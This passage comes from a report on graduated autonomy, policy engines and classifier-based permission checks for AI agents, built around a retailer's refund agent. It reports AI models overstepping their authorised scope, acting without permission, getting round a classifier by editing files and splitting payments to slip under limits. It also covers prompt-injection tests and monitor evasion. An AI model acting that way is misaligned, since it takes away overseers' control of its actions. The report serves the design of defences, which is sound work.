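| Trusted | 71–90 | 76 | Execute and modify, while the system flags anomalies for review |
| Autonomous | 91–100 | 96 | Use everything, with an audit only afterwards |

The system demotes agents faster than it promotes them. Every new agent starts on probation, regardless of its test results, and rises only if its score stays above the promotion threshold for the whole 50-action window. It moves down immediately if its safety score falls below a separate floor or if the system detects an injection attack. It also loses its tier if its total score falls below the bottom of that tier's range; the extra 5 points required for promotion don't apply. An agent in the supervised tier therefore stays there while its score wavers between 70 and 74.

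When one agent passes a task to another, the lowest tier in the chain applies. This stops an agent from using permissions it hasn't earned. For example, if the retailer added a chat assistant that was still on probation, the assistant couldn't get a refund paid by asking a trusted refund agent to do it.

#### Why safety needs its own floor

The five-part total can hide a safety problem. An agent with 60 for safety and 98 for everything else scores

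0.8 × 98 + 0.2 × 60 = 90.4

which puts it at the very top of the trusted range. Even an agent with zero for safety would score 80 if it were perfect in every other way, and that is enough for promotion to the trusted tier. AWS recognises the problem and makes safety an independent floor that other scores can't offset.

However, it doesn't publish a value for the floor. Human reviewers also affect the safety score. If they reject 30 per cent of an agent's proposed actions, its safety score cannot exceed 70. With a safety score of 70 and 98 for everything else, the total is 92.4, which is still in the autonomous range. The rejections would end the agent's autonomy only if the floor were above 70. This safeguard also requires attentive reviewers, since a reviewer who approves everything will never lower the score.

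#### What 50 actions can prove

Fifty actions without a failure are weak evidence that an agent is reliable. An agent with a failure rate of *f* completes all 50 without failing with probability (1 − f)^50, which equals 5 per cent when f is about 5.8 per cent. At 95 per cent confidence, the record is therefore compatible with a failure rate as high as 5.8 per cent. If an agent with that failure rate paid 1,000 refunds a month, about 58 would be wrong.

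The retailer loses money to the agent's mistakes as well as to customers' wrongful claims. Suppose reviewers catch three quarters of both. If the agent might be wrong 5.8 per cent of the time, the limit for established customers falls to 6 / (0.063 × 0.75), or about $127, and the limit for new ones to about $82. This calculation is cautious because 50 actions are too few to show whether the true error rate is much lower.

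A limit of $1,000 for established customers makes sense only if the two rates add up to no more than 0.8 per cent. The customer rate is 0.5 per cent, so the agent's rate can be at most 0.3 per cent. Showing that the agent's rate is that low takes about 1,000 refunds in a row without a mistake. Having a person review all of them in advance would cost the retailer $6,000. The retailer could spend less by starting with a limit of around $80, letting the agent pay refunds up to that amount, and having staff check them afterwards.

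The actions also have to be the right kind. On probation an agent can only read and list, so its first 50 actions reveal little about how it will handle refunds. The retailer should keep a separate count for each type of action and restart the counts when the model changes. AWS warns that a new prompt or a model update can make an accurate agent wrong the next day. Its design tests each changed version and blocks the release if the agent makes a single unauthorised tool call in any adversarial test.

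AWS published no outcome data with the design, so readers can't tell from it whether the weights suit any particular business or whether companies using such tiers lose less money than others. AWS also sells the services the design runs on. It presents the weights and tier boundaries as a starting template, which seems the right way to treat them.

The retailer would do better to borrow AWS's mechanism without its permissions. In AWS's design, the top tier gives full access, so a good enough record removes every limit. Under the retailer's rule, the agent's record sets one more limit, and the lowest limit still applies. An agent with a flawless record still can't pay a new account more than $200 without review, because the agent's reliability doesn't make the customer any more likely to be honest.

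### Enforcement outside the agent

All of this assumes that the agent can't exceed its limit, and a written instruction can't guarantee this. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved its model GPT-6.1 Astra after tests in which the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope. Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns* reports that in those tests it also went ahead with tasks without asking the user's permission.

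In *A Vision for Access Control in LLM-based Agent Systems*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2025) would also keep permission decisions away from the agent's main model, because text from outsiders can steer it. They propose a dedicated engine that assesses each request but takes no part in the task. They also consider building the engine into the agent, because a separate one may be slow and miss some of the context, but this would give up part of the protection they want.

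Their position paper has no experiments, but it adds a useful option between permitting and refusing. In its example, a senior manager who asks for a summary of a financial report gets the full figures, while a junior analyst gets an overview without client names. The retailer's agent could similarly confirm that a parcel has arrived without reading out the address.

#### How the policy engine decides

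AWS sells a policy engine that enforces rules on an agent's tool calls. A gateway between the agent and its tools intercepts every call. As AWS's *Policy Overview* explains, the engine receives the caller's identity from a login token, the name of the tool, and the exact values the agent has filled in. One rule in the documentation lets an account named "refund-agent" pay refunds of less than $500.

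AWS also gives an example rule with a limit of $1,000, the same as the retailer's ceiling. The rule requires an amount below $1,000, so it would block a refund of exactly $1,000, which the retailer means to allow.

The engine denies actions by default and permits one only if at least one rule allows it and none forbids it. According to AWS's *Policy authoring guide*, an engine with no rules denies everything. SEAgent, by contrast, allows any action that no policy matches.

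Prohibitions are also a quick way to stop an agent. AWS's *policy common patterns* includes one rule that blocks every tool and another that blocks only refunds, so in a wave of fraud the retailer could stop refunds while customers continued to track their parcels. AWS's graduated design also uses prohibitions to enforce its tiers. The system forbids an agent on probation to write, execute or delete, lifts the prohibition on promotion and restores it on demotion. The gateway also hides forbidden tools from the agent, so the agent is unlikely to try them.

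The design also runs a second set of checks inside the agent's own process, such as a search for known attack phrases. These checks are fast, but an attacker can get past a phrase search by changing the wording, and AWS treats the checks only as a first filter.

#### Where the engine gets its facts

The $500 rule would not be enough for the retailer. The tool call in the example contains an order number and an amount, but the rule checks only the amount and the name of the agent's account, so it would allow a refund on another customer's order.

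To apply the retailer's rule, the engine also needs to know who owns the order, what it cost, how old the account is and how much the customer has received this month. It should look these facts up in the retailer's authoritative databases (its systems of record), under the account that the customer has logged in to, rather than take them from the agent. If the refund tool had a field for the age of the account, the agent could fill it with the newcomer's claim that he has shopped there for years, and the engine would then apply the wrong limit. Bradatsch and colleagues' architecture avoids this by having the engine fetch its attributes from a separate information service.

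To enforce the exposure cap, the retailer has to keep a running total of each customer's refunds in its own database, because AWS's rules can only take account of earlier events in the same session, and a customer can start a new one. The engine also has to reserve the amount when it permits a refund. Otherwise, if a customer makes claims in two chats at once and both checks happen before either payment, both claims will be checked against the full $500. If the database is down, the engine should send the refund to a reviewer instead of assuming that the customer has received nothing.

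A policy engine can guarantee things about an agent that no advance test can. Shi and colleagues argue that nobody can write a program that checks, for every possible agent, whether it will ever attempt a forbidden action. Their proof uses an agent that simulates another program and deletes important files only if that program stops. A perfect checker would have to determine whether the program stops, which no general method can do for every program. A policy engine can withhold permission when the agent proposes an action, such as a $1,200 refund, so it doesn't have to predict what the agent will do.

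The same paper points out that checks on single steps can miss a harmful sequence. A refund agent that can't pay $300 to a new account might try two payments of $150, perhaps only to help. The engine should add earlier refunds on the same order to each new one, so that the second payment brings the total to $300 and exceeds the $200 limit.

AWS's engine returns only "allow" or "deny", but the retailer also needs "review". The retailer can add software that passes a refund to a member of staff if it was refused only because of its amount, and notifies the agent that the customer has to wait. Refunds that fail a required condition, such as those on another customer's order, stay refused. The reviewer's approval should cover only the refund they reviewed, like the single-use permissions for urgent requests.

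Before the engine affects customers, the retailer can run it in log-only mode, where it records its decisions without enforcing them. Staff can then look for honest claims it would have delayed and bad ones it would have paid. But until someone turns on enforcement, the agent can still make any payment the log marks as refused.

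## Letting a model judge whether an action fits its context

The retailer can write rules for its support agent because the agent has only four actions, and the facts that matter, such as the amount and the owner of the order, are in a database. Suppose the retailer also gives its office staff a general assistant that can send email, move files and run commands. An employee asks it to clear out her inbox. Deleting an old newsletter is harmless, but deleting the only copy of a supplier's contract isn't, and a policy engine that checks only the tool's name would treat both deletions the same way.

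Tsai and Bagdasarian (2025) give a similar example in *Contextual Agent Security*. Whether an agent should delete an email depends on what the email says, what the user wants to do and whether the account is for work or personal use. Nobody can list every combination in advance, and the problem grows as agents can do more.

People stop reading approval prompts when they see many of them, so several designs have a language model judge doubtful actions instead of asking the user about each one.

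### A classifier that approves each action

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask the user before running most commands or changing a file. In *auto mode*, a classifier (a separate language model) decides instead. Auto mode became the default for individual and team subscribers in August 2026, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) says later versions start in auto mode on every plan.

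Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that many actions skip the classifier. Tools that only read or search run immediately. Edits to files inside the project folder also run immediately, because version control lets the user inspect them later. The classifier checks the rest, including shell commands, web requests and changes elsewhere on the computer. A fast filter first gives a yes-or-no answer, biased towards blocking. If it flags an action, the model reconsiders it step by step, which clears most of the false alarms.

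The classifier reads the user's messages, the project's standing instructions and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that the agent can't argue for a bad action. It also removes tool results, because outsiders can plant instructions in web pages and files. This leaves the classifier with less information about where things came from. If the agent cancels a job called "abc123" that the user never named, the classifier has no way to check whether the agent found the name in a list or made it up.

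Anthropic's documentation gives the order in which the rules apply:

1. Before the classifier runs, the software checks "deny" and "ask" rules. A deny rule blocks the action, and an ask rule always prompts the user.
2. Inside the classifier, "hard deny" rules block an action whatever the user wants. The built-in one covers data exfiltration, such as sending secrets outside the organisation.
3. "Soft deny" rules block other risky actions, such as a force push, which overwrites the shared history of a project's code.
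4. Listed exceptions override soft denials.
5. The user can also override a soft denial, but only by describing the exact action. A request to clean up the code doesn't authorise a force push, while a request to force-push a particular branch does.

A hard denial blocks an action only if the model recognises that the rule applies. Anthropic tested an earlier version of the classifier on 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data, and it missed 5.7 per cent. For actions that must never run, Anthropic recommends deny rules set by an administrator, which don't depend on a model's judgement. The retailer's ban on unreviewed changes to payout details should be one of these rules.

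When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and can look for a safer way to do the job. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval, or stops if no user is available.

The fifth rule assumes that the user has the right to authorise the action. A programmer working on her own code usually does, but in customer support the user is the person requesting the money. *Ajar* (2026), a study of agent defences, found that auto mode allowed every call tested when the instruction came in the user's message. If the retailer applied the same principle, the newcomer could authorise his own refund by asking for it precisely enough. The retailer would have to tell its classifier to treat a customer's message as a claim to check, and the policy engine would still have to enforce the limits.

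### Approval fatigue

Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97 per cent of permission prompts. This suggests that they approve out of habit but doesn't prove it, since most of the commands are probably safe. At the retailer, 4 per cent of new-account claims are wrongful and reviewers catch three quarters of them, so the reviewers too would approve 97 per cent. The approval rate doesn't show whether people reject the right 3 per cent, which is what matters.

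Anthropic paid for a study of 1,053 professional testers, hired through a research vendor. They did coding work in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so the dangerous command could not run.

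The testers blocked 143 of the commands (13.6 per cent), while auto mode blocked 937 of them (89 per cent). The testers' rate fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts, but auto mode's rate stayed flat.

Auto mode let through only six of the commands that the testers blocked, so a tired person's review added very little to the classifier's. Requiring approval from both the testers and auto mode would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6 per cent.

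The testers weren't working on their own projects, and developers might check a command more carefully if it could wipe their own files. Anthropic also sells the product it tested, and it doesn't say how many harmless commands auto mode would have blocked in the same sessions. That figure matters because a classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100 per cent. These problems probably exaggerate the gap, but it is so wide that they are unlikely to explain all of it.

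Anthropic's data from real use support the same conclusion, but less strongly. In May and June 2026, Anthropic examined sessions that its safety systems had flagged. It found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for in 6.3 per cent of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. A model graded the harm, and the two groups of users may have been doing different work.

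Two outside organisations tested auto mode against deliberate attacks. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, worked with Anthropic on a two-week pilot that inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic then strengthened the classifier, and its miss rate fell from 12 to 7 per cent. Some of the improvement was on attacks Anthropic had never seen, which makes it less likely that the company had only patched the examples it had received.

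Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs to test 72 scenarios of indirect prompt injection, with ten attempts at each. No attack succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. But even when Trajectory Labs bypassed the permission checks, attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09 per cent of the time on average, so there were very few successful attacks for auto mode to prevent. The results for OpenAI's Codex are more informative about automatic review in general, because its Auto-review mode reduced the success rate of attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol from 19.03 to 5.83 per cent.

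### What weak review does to the refund limit

The retailer's limit, c/(pq), depends on the share of wrongful claims that reviewers catch. If they caught only 13.6 per cent, as Anthropic's testers did, the limit for new accounts would rise from $200 to

6 / (0.04 × 0.136) ≈ $1,100

and the $1,000 ceiling would apply. At the testers' late-session rate of 5 per cent, the formula would give $3,000.

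It seems perverse that worse reviewers should lead to larger unreviewed refunds. But the formula only compares the cost of a review with what the review saves, and one that catches about one wrongful claim in seven saves little. It doesn't show that large unreviewed refunds are safe. For a $1,000 claim from a new account, the expected costs are:

| What the retailer does | Expected cost |
|---|---|
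| Pays without review | $40.00 |
| Reviews, catching 13.6% of wrongful claims | $40.56 |
| Reviews, catching 75% of wrongful claims | $16.00 |

Skipping the weak review saves 56 cents but leaves an expected loss of $40, five times the loss on an unreviewed $200 refund. Restoring the catch rate to 75 per cent saves more than $24. A retailer that finds its reviewers this inattentive should therefore improve the reviews, perhaps by giving each person fewer claims and showing the delivery record next to each claim.

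Refund reviewers may do better than the testers because judging claims is their main job, whereas a permission prompt interrupts a programmer's work. But the testers' commands looked dangerous, while a false claim about missing headphones looks just like a true one.

For the same reason, the 89 per cent catch rate probably doesn't carry over to refunds. Auto mode can recognise a dangerous command by reading it, but no model can tell from a customer's message alone whether the parcel arrived. If a classifier did catch 89 per cent of wrongful claims and cost two cents a check (an invented price), it would be worth running on every refund above about 56 cents, ignoring false alarms.

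### When it is unclear what the user authorised

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode on requests that were dangerous mainly because they were vague. The researchers, at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology and ETH Zurich, describe the study as the first independent evaluation of auto mode. The full run cost $16.09 in model fees.

They gave Claude Code 128 requests to delete old code branches, cancel computing jobs, restart services or delete stored files. The requests varied in how explicit they were, how many items they covered and how much was at stake. For each request, a fixed rule determined which items the user had authorised. For example, a request to cancel "my stale job for ticket 4812" authorised cancelling one job but not another with almost the same name.

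The agent attempted 253 actions that would have changed something. Auto mode allowed 115 of the 142 unsafe ones (81.0 per cent) and blocked 22 of the 111 safe ones (19.8 per cent).

Part of the problem was that many actions bypassed the classifier. When the agent couldn't find the usual command for cancelling a job or deleting a stored file, it often edited the project file that listed them. Auto mode doesn't check edits inside the project folder, so all 51 unsafe edits went through. The retailer avoids this weakness by giving its refund tool no destination field.

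The classifier also did badly on the 160 actions it did check. The table compares this result with Anthropic's own tests:

| Actions tested | Who ran and paid for the test | Dangerous actions missed | Safe actions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,053 clearly dangerous commands | Anthropic, with a research vendor | 11% | Not reported |
| 52 real cases of an agent overstepping | Anthropic | 17% | 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary calls |
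| 160 actions on ambiguous requests | Ji and colleagues | 70.3% | 31.9% |

These rates are compatible because the tests used different actions. Anthropic's 52 cases came from ordinary work in which an agent had gone too far by accident. Ji and colleagues put authorised and unauthorised items side by side. The classifier missed the most when the command looked routine and the danger depended on whether the user had authorised that particular item.

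Anthropic found a similar weakness in its own data. In most of the misses it examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly judged that the user had agreed to the action. The 17 per cent figure comes from only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9 to 30 per cent.

Anthropic says auto mode should block the agent from acting on a guess when a request is vague, and its examples include "clean up old branches" and "cancel my job". On similar requests in the stress test, auto mode allowed 17 of 22 unsafe branch deletions and 17 of 32 unsafe job cancellations. The agent completed 32.8 per cent of all tasks safely in auto mode, compared with 29.7 per cent with no permission checks, a difference of only four tasks.

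The stress test was limited to one model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, with simulated tools and one run per request. Another Claude model judged which actions were safe, though a human checker agreed with it on 44 of 50. The results date from April 2026, and Anthropic has since given the classifier more information about the code it protects, so the current version may do better.

*Same Operation, Different Permission* (2026) proposes a benchmark that isolates consent. It keeps the requested action the same and changes only the evidence that someone authorised it, for example by withdrawing a permission or changing who issued it. A reviewer that always approves or always refuses gets half the cases wrong.

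Even clear consent doesn't help if the user doesn't know what a command will do. In *Shall We Approve?* (2026), a user asked the agent to deploy a project with a particular tool, and auto mode allowed it. The tool also overwrote the project's source code. The researchers ran auto mode with another company's model as the classifier, so Anthropic's own might have decided differently. They propose running the command first in a sandbox, an isolated copy of the system, and showing the approver a short report of what changed. This added only about a fifth of a cent per task to the approver's model fees, but it works only for actions that a sandbox can imitate. Even then, a trial run would show that a refund sends $120 to a customer, but not whether the customer is owed the money.

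Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. In the retailer's office assistant, a classifier would make the most sense for actions that staff can undo and that no written rule covers well.

### Writing a policy for each task

A model can also make its judgement before the agent starts work. Tsai and Bagdasarian at Google built Conseca, a prototype in which a language model writes a new security policy for each task. Ordinary software then enforces the policy, so the same action always gets the same decision.

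The model that writes the policy gets the user's request, descriptions of the tools and any context the developer trusts. In the prototype, that context includes email addresses, folder names and the date, but not the text of emails. Anyone can send an email, and hidden instructions in one might cause the model to write a looser policy. The agent can still read the emails, since it may need them for the task.

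In one example, a user called Alice asks the agent to find unread work emails and reply to any that are urgent. The policy lets the agent send mail only from Alice's account to addresses at her company, and only with "urgent" in the subject line. It forbids deleting anything. It also gives a reason for each rule, which a person can check. If the agent tries something else, Conseca refuses and returns the reason so the agent can change its plan.

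The example also shows how such a policy can go wrong. If an urgent email has the subject "Server down", an ordinary reply wouldn't contain the word "urgent", so Conseca would block it.

Tsai and Bagdasarian tested the prototype on 20 office tasks, with five trials each, using Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, by now an old model:

| Policy | Tasks completed, out of 20 | Blocked inappropriate actions? |
|---|---|---|
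| None | 14.0 | No |
| Fixed, allows everything except deletion | 12.2 | No |
| Fixed, allows no changes | 0.0 | Yes |
| Conseca | 12.0 | Yes |

Conseca completed almost as many tasks as the permissive fixed policy. There is much less evidence on how well it blocks unwanted actions, because the only test was a single planted email that told the agent to forward messages about security problems. Without a policy, the agent forwarded them even when the user had only asked it to sort her mail. Conseca blocked the forwarding except when the user had asked the agent to carry out the tasks in urgent emails, in which case she might have wanted the messages forwarded.

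If a user tells an agent to "do what my manager's email asks", the model that writes Conseca's policy would have to read the email to determine which actions the task needs, and reading it would expose the model to manipulation. Conseca also checks one action at a time, so it would allow an agent to send a hundred emails if each was acceptable by itself.

The prototype trusts the user's request, so it has the same problem with refunds as auto mode. If the newcomer asks for a $900 refund to a new card, a policy written to fulfil his request might allow it. The retailer could safely use a generated policy to narrow the agent's permissions for one conversation, for example by blocking refunds when a customer only wants to track a parcel, because the existing limits would still apply if the policy was too loose.

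### Predicting what the user would allow

In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) tried to predict how each user would answer permission requests. They asked 205 paid participants to imagine training a personal assistant. Each participant decided whether the assistant could share particular data, such as a passport number or a list of favourite films, to complete a task. The possible answers were "always", "yes, but ask me next time", "no, but ask me next time" and "never".

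Participants chose "always" for 55.6 per cent of requests about entertainment but only 22.2 per cent of those about finance. To predict these answers, the researchers gave a language model each person's earlier decisions and some facts about them, such as age and attitude to privacy. They also gave it suggestions from a recommendation system that looks for people who have made similar choices.

The combined model predicted 85.1 per cent of decisions correctly. Accuracy rose to 94.4 per cent on its most confident predictions, but these covered only 25.9 per cent of requests, so the user would still have to answer the other three quarters. When the model decided every request, it granted 15.2 per cent of those the user would have refused.

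Without a record of a person's earlier decisions, the model was 66.9 per cent accurate. A program that approved every request would have done slightly better, because participants had allowed 69.3 per cent of the requests in the data, but it would also have granted every request that people wanted to refuse. Giving the model a person's decisions from only one to four tasks raised its accuracy by 10.8 percentage points.

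The test was also easier than real use, because Wu and colleagues counted only "always" and "never" answers and left out cases in which people wanted the assistant to ask again. Participants answered "always" or "never" less than half the time. The model was less accurate for people whose decisions depended heavily on context. One participant usually shared data about travel and health but refused in finance and shopping, and the model correctly predicted only 49 per cent of their choices.

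An assistant trained on a careless user's answers would repeat that user's mistakes more quickly, even if it predicted the answers perfectly. When the assistant presented unnecessary data as necessary and participants believed it, they shared the data about 78 per cent of the time. Wu and colleagues found that people granted too much far more often than too little.

This method suits decisions that belong to the user, such as whether an employee's assistant may put her phone number in an email. It can't help the retailer decide on refunds, because the model predicts what the user would approve, and a customer would approve his own refund.

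### Asking only when something looks sensitive

If people stop reading frequent prompts, an agent might get better answers by asking less often. *Autonomy Reshapes How Personalization Affects Privacy Concerns and Trust in LLM Agents* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested this in an experiment with 450 people.

Participants first gave the agent real personal information, including facts they didn't want others to know. The agent then spoke for them in an online group chat with simulated colleagues or relatives. For one group of participants, the agent needed approval for every message. For another, it asked for approval only when a second model detected something sensitive. For the rest, it sent everything without asking.

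The researchers also varied whether the agent had all the participant's information, only the parts the participant was willing to share, or none. Combining the two factors gave nine groups of 50.

When the agent asked only about sensitive messages instead of all of them, participants trusted it more, by an estimated 0.49 on the study's trust scale, and worried less about privacy, by an estimated 0.79 on its privacy concern scale. Giving an agent access to secrets generally made people trust it less, but the drop was smaller when it asked selectively. Full autonomy did not differ significantly from approving every message.

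People also felt more in control when the agent asked selectively, even though they approved fewer messages, and they were better at spotting leaks of private information. The warnings about sensitive content looked the same in every group, so their design doesn't explain the difference. Approval fatigue might explain it, since people who rarely see a prompt have more reason to read it. The experiment didn't test this directly, and a chat within a 12-to-15-minute study is too short to show whether people would still read the prompts after a month.

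The retailer could use the same approach for its support agent's messages. A second model could check each draft for another customer's address or a reference to someone's health, and hold only the drafts that contain such details for staff to review. But Zhang and colleagues measured people's trust in the agent, and trust could rise even if the detector worked badly. If it missed half of the sensitive drafts, staff would see fewer prompts and have no sign that anything was wrong.

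## How context signals are faked, earned and stolen

A customer can't talk the retailer's policy engine into exceeding a limit, but he may be able to change the facts that set it. There are six main ways to do this, and each leaves a different trace in the retailer's records:

| How the signal is obtained | Example at the retailer | Trace |
|---|---|---|
| Asserted | A customer of nine days says he has shopped there for years | A statement in the chat that nothing in the order history supports |
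| Earned, then spent | Someone places small orders for months in order to make one large false claim | No claims at first, a large one soon after the account qualifies, then silence |
| Stolen or bought | A thief logs in with another customer's password | A new device, password or delivery address shortly before the claim |
| Multiplied | One person opens ten accounts, or makes several claims of $190 | Shared addresses, cards or wording, or a cluster of claims just under a limit |
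| Planted | A false note in a customer's file says that a manager has approved her refunds | A note with no matching event, or an author who had no reason to write it |
| Relabelled | A request for a new payout card arrives as a delivery query | A mismatch between the conversation's label and the tool the agent calls |

Assertions are easy to make, and the retailer already guards against most false ones. Its engine takes the account's age from the database and doesn't refund more when a customer claims to have a deadline, which may even count against the request. But the database can't show whether a parcel reached the customer's hands, so a customer can still get any refund within the limit by saying it didn't.

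The traces also differ in when they appear. A stolen account may show a new device or address before the thief asks for anything, which gives the retailer a chance to stop him. An account built up for fraud looks like an honest one until the false claim, and by the time its owner stops using it, the money is gone. A bought account can be harder to spot than a stolen one, because the seller gave up the password willingly and won't report a break-in.

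All of these traces can have innocent explanations. People move house and buy new phones, and students in one residence share an address. If the retailer sells a lot of products at $199, honest claims will also cluster just below $200, so it should compare that price's share of claims with its share of orders before suspecting anyone.

### What an account is worth to a fraudster

Suppose a fraudster falsely reports that goods never arrived. He can do this from a throwaway account that costs $5 to set up, from an account he has built up for $120 by placing orders he didn't need, or from a stolen established account that costs $40. (These prices are invented, like the retailer's other figures.) His profit depends on how much the agent will pay without review:

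| Account | Cost | Profit if every account has a $200 limit | Profit if established accounts have a $1,000 limit | Profit if he uses the whole 30-day exposure cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Throwaway | $5 | $195 | $195 | $495 |
| Built up | $120 | $80 | $880 | $1,880 |
| Stolen | $40 | $160 | $960 | $1,960 |

If every account had the same limit, a fraudster would do best with a throwaway account and have no reason to imitate an established customer. A higher limit for established accounts gives him a reason. A stolen account becomes more profitable than a throwaway one once that limit passes $235, and an account he has built up himself becomes more profitable than a throwaway one once the limit passes $315.

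These profits are per account, though, and for the $120 that one built-up account costs, he could open 24 throwaway accounts and make $4,680. The higher limit therefore matters most to fraudsters who can't open many accounts without being noticed. If the retailer gets better at linking throwaway accounts to one another, it should expect some of their owners to try established accounts instead.

The calculation makes several assumptions that favor the fraudster. If he has to sell the goods at half price, one claim earns him $95, $380 or $460, although the order of the three stays the same. The thief also can't send a refund to his own card, because payout details have a ceiling of zero. He would need the agent to reship the real customer's goods to an address he controls, so he can get the $960 only if the reshipping tool accepts a new address.

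The table also leaves out the risk of prosecution and most people's reluctance to steal. In the retailer's sample, 96 per cent of claims from new accounts were honest, although a false one could have earned $195. So the table is a better guide to which kind of fraud a determined fraudster would choose than to how many customers will commit fraud.

### How imitation changes the limit

If fraudsters imitate established customers, the signal loses its value for everybody who has it. Suppose wrongful claims among established accounts rise from 0.5 to 3 per cent. The justified limit falls from $1,600 to

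6 / (0.03 × 0.75) ≈ $267

The first part of this fall has no effect because of the $1,000 ceiling: the formula doesn't go below $1,000 until the rate passes 0.8 per cent. After that, honest customers start to lose out. The established customer who got $900 at once in the earlier example would have to wait for a review, which costs $6 and saves about $20 on average.

A few fraudsters can do this. If established customers make 1,000 claims a month and five are wrongful, another 26 false claims raise the rate of wrongful claims from 0.5 to about 3 per cent.

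At a limit of $267, a built-up account earns a fraudster only $147, less than a throwaway one. Fraudsters therefore stop building accounts, though a stolen one still earns them $227. If most of the 26 false claims came from built-up accounts, the rate of false claims drops again. A retailer that recalculates the limit from recent claims would then raise it to $1,000, and fraudsters would start building accounts again.

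The retailer could avoid this cycle by choosing a limit that accounts for how fraudsters will respond. At $315, building an account is no better for a fraudster than opening a throwaway one. If 100 honest claims a month fall between $315 and $1,000, reviewing them costs $600, whereas 26 false claims of $1,000 would cost $26,000. The formula c/(pq) doesn't give this limit by itself, because it treats p as fixed when p depends on the limit.

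### Strategic classification

Strategic classification is the study of how to set a rule when people will change their behaviour to satisfy it. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) starts with an example about school admissions. The number of books in a household predicts how well a child does at school, but if a school used it to choose pupils, parents could fill an attic with unread books.

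They model the problem as a game between two players. "Jury" publishes a rule *f* that accepts (+1) or rejects (−1) each applicant. "Contestant" sees the rule and can change his features from *x* to *y* at a cost *c(x, y)*. He chooses the *y* that maximises

f(y) − c(x, y)

Contestant's payoff rises from −1 to +1 if Jury accepts him, so he changes his features only if the change itself lowers his payoff by less than 2. Jury wants her rule to judge him correctly on his original features. Because she moves first, she should choose the rule that works best after he has responded, even if another rule would fit the old data better.

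An established account earns the retailer's fraudster $800 more than a throwaway one and costs him $115 more to build. One defence is to require so much order history that building an account is no longer worthwhile. Suppose the $120 cost of building one comes from ten orders that each lose him $12. The retailer would have to require 68 orders to make a built-up account less profitable than a throwaway one. An honest customer who orders once a month would need more than five and a half years to qualify. Even then, the requirement might not stop the use of stolen accounts, since a thief doesn't have to place the orders himself.

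How well Jury can do depends on the costs. Hardt and colleagues' main result covers "separable" costs, which have the form

c(x, y) = max{0, c₂(y) − c₁(x)}

In the school example, a family with 50 books that wants 100 pays only for the missing ones. When costs work this way, the researchers give an efficient method that comes as close as desired to the best accuracy Jury could achieve against a strategic Contestant. They extend it to cases where Contestant takes the cheapest of several routes, which resembles a fraudster's choice between building an account and stealing one. They also prove that, for costs in general, even getting close to the best rule is computationally intractable (NP-hard).

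They also tested the method on spam reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network. It classified reviews more accurately than a standard method once there was a little gaming, even when their assumptions about spammers' costs were partly wrong. The gaming was simulated from a model of those costs, so the test doesn't show how real spammers would have responded.

*PAC-Learning for Strategic Classification* (2020) calls the assumption of separable costs strong and somewhat unrealistic. It also lets people differ in how much they want a given result. This fits the retailer's case, because a customer who never intends to make a false claim gains little from a higher limit and probably won't spend $120 to get one.

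Hardt and colleagues doubt that keeping a rule secret is a robust way to prevent gaming, since information leaks and outsiders can often work out the rule from its decisions. A fraudster could find the retailer's $200 limit by noting which claims the agent pays at once. Customers may also have a legal right to some explanation, as the Dun & Bradstreet case showed.

### When changing a signal is an improvement

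People can change their behaviour to satisfy a rule without cheating. Hardt and colleagues define gaming broadly enough to include conduct that is honest and within the rules, such as buying the books. *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?* (2018) objects that some of the effort people put into meeting a standard is real self-improvement, which an evaluator may want to encourage.

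*Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (Miller, Milli and Hardt, 2019) distinguishes gaming from improvement. Gaming changes the prediction about a person but not the quality the rule is meant to predict, while improvement changes both. For example, suppose an employer favours programmers who contribute to open-source projects. An applicant who contributes more has improved if contributing makes people better programmers, but has only gamed the rule if good programmers merely tend to contribute more. The employer can't tell which is true from the correlation between contributions and skill alone.

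At the retailer, the quality is how likely a customer's future claims are to be wrongful. Placing ten cheap orders is gaming because it doesn't make a fraudster more honest. But if a customer who keeps overlooking parcels on her porch starts collecting them from a staffed pickup point, she will make fewer mistaken claims, and a higher limit for her would reflect a real change.

Miller and colleagues prove that designing a rule that encourages improvement is at least as hard as working out what causes what. They also warn against using only signals that cause the quality, because a rule can encourage improvement through a symptom if the easiest way to change the symptom also changes its cause. For example, a record of few missing-parcel claims doesn't cause parcels to arrive, but the easiest way for our customer to get such a record may be to use the pickup point.

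Repeated dealings can make honesty more attractive. Huang, Alkarmi and Liu (2026), in *Multi-Level Strategic Classification*, model a ladder on which people are promoted for passing a test and moved down for failing it. Each person can put in real effort at a unit cost of c⁺ or fake the result at a lower unit cost of c⁻. Real effort has lasting value, because a fraction γ of what it achieves carries over to the next round. People also discount future rewards by a factor β. Nobody chooses real effort, however the designer sets the tests, if

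(1 − βγ)c⁺ > c⁻

With β and γ both at 0.9, the left side is 0.19c⁺, so the ladder is bound to fail only if faking costs less than 19 per cent as much as real effort. Huang and colleagues show that otherwise, under mild conditions, a series of tests can lead people to climb as high as the designer likes through honest effort alone.

But β is close to zero for a fraudster who plans to make one large claim and disappear. The left side is then approximately c⁺, and the fraudster does better by faking whenever that costs less. Raising limits in steps would mostly influence customers who mean to stay, while the retailer is most worried about those who don't.

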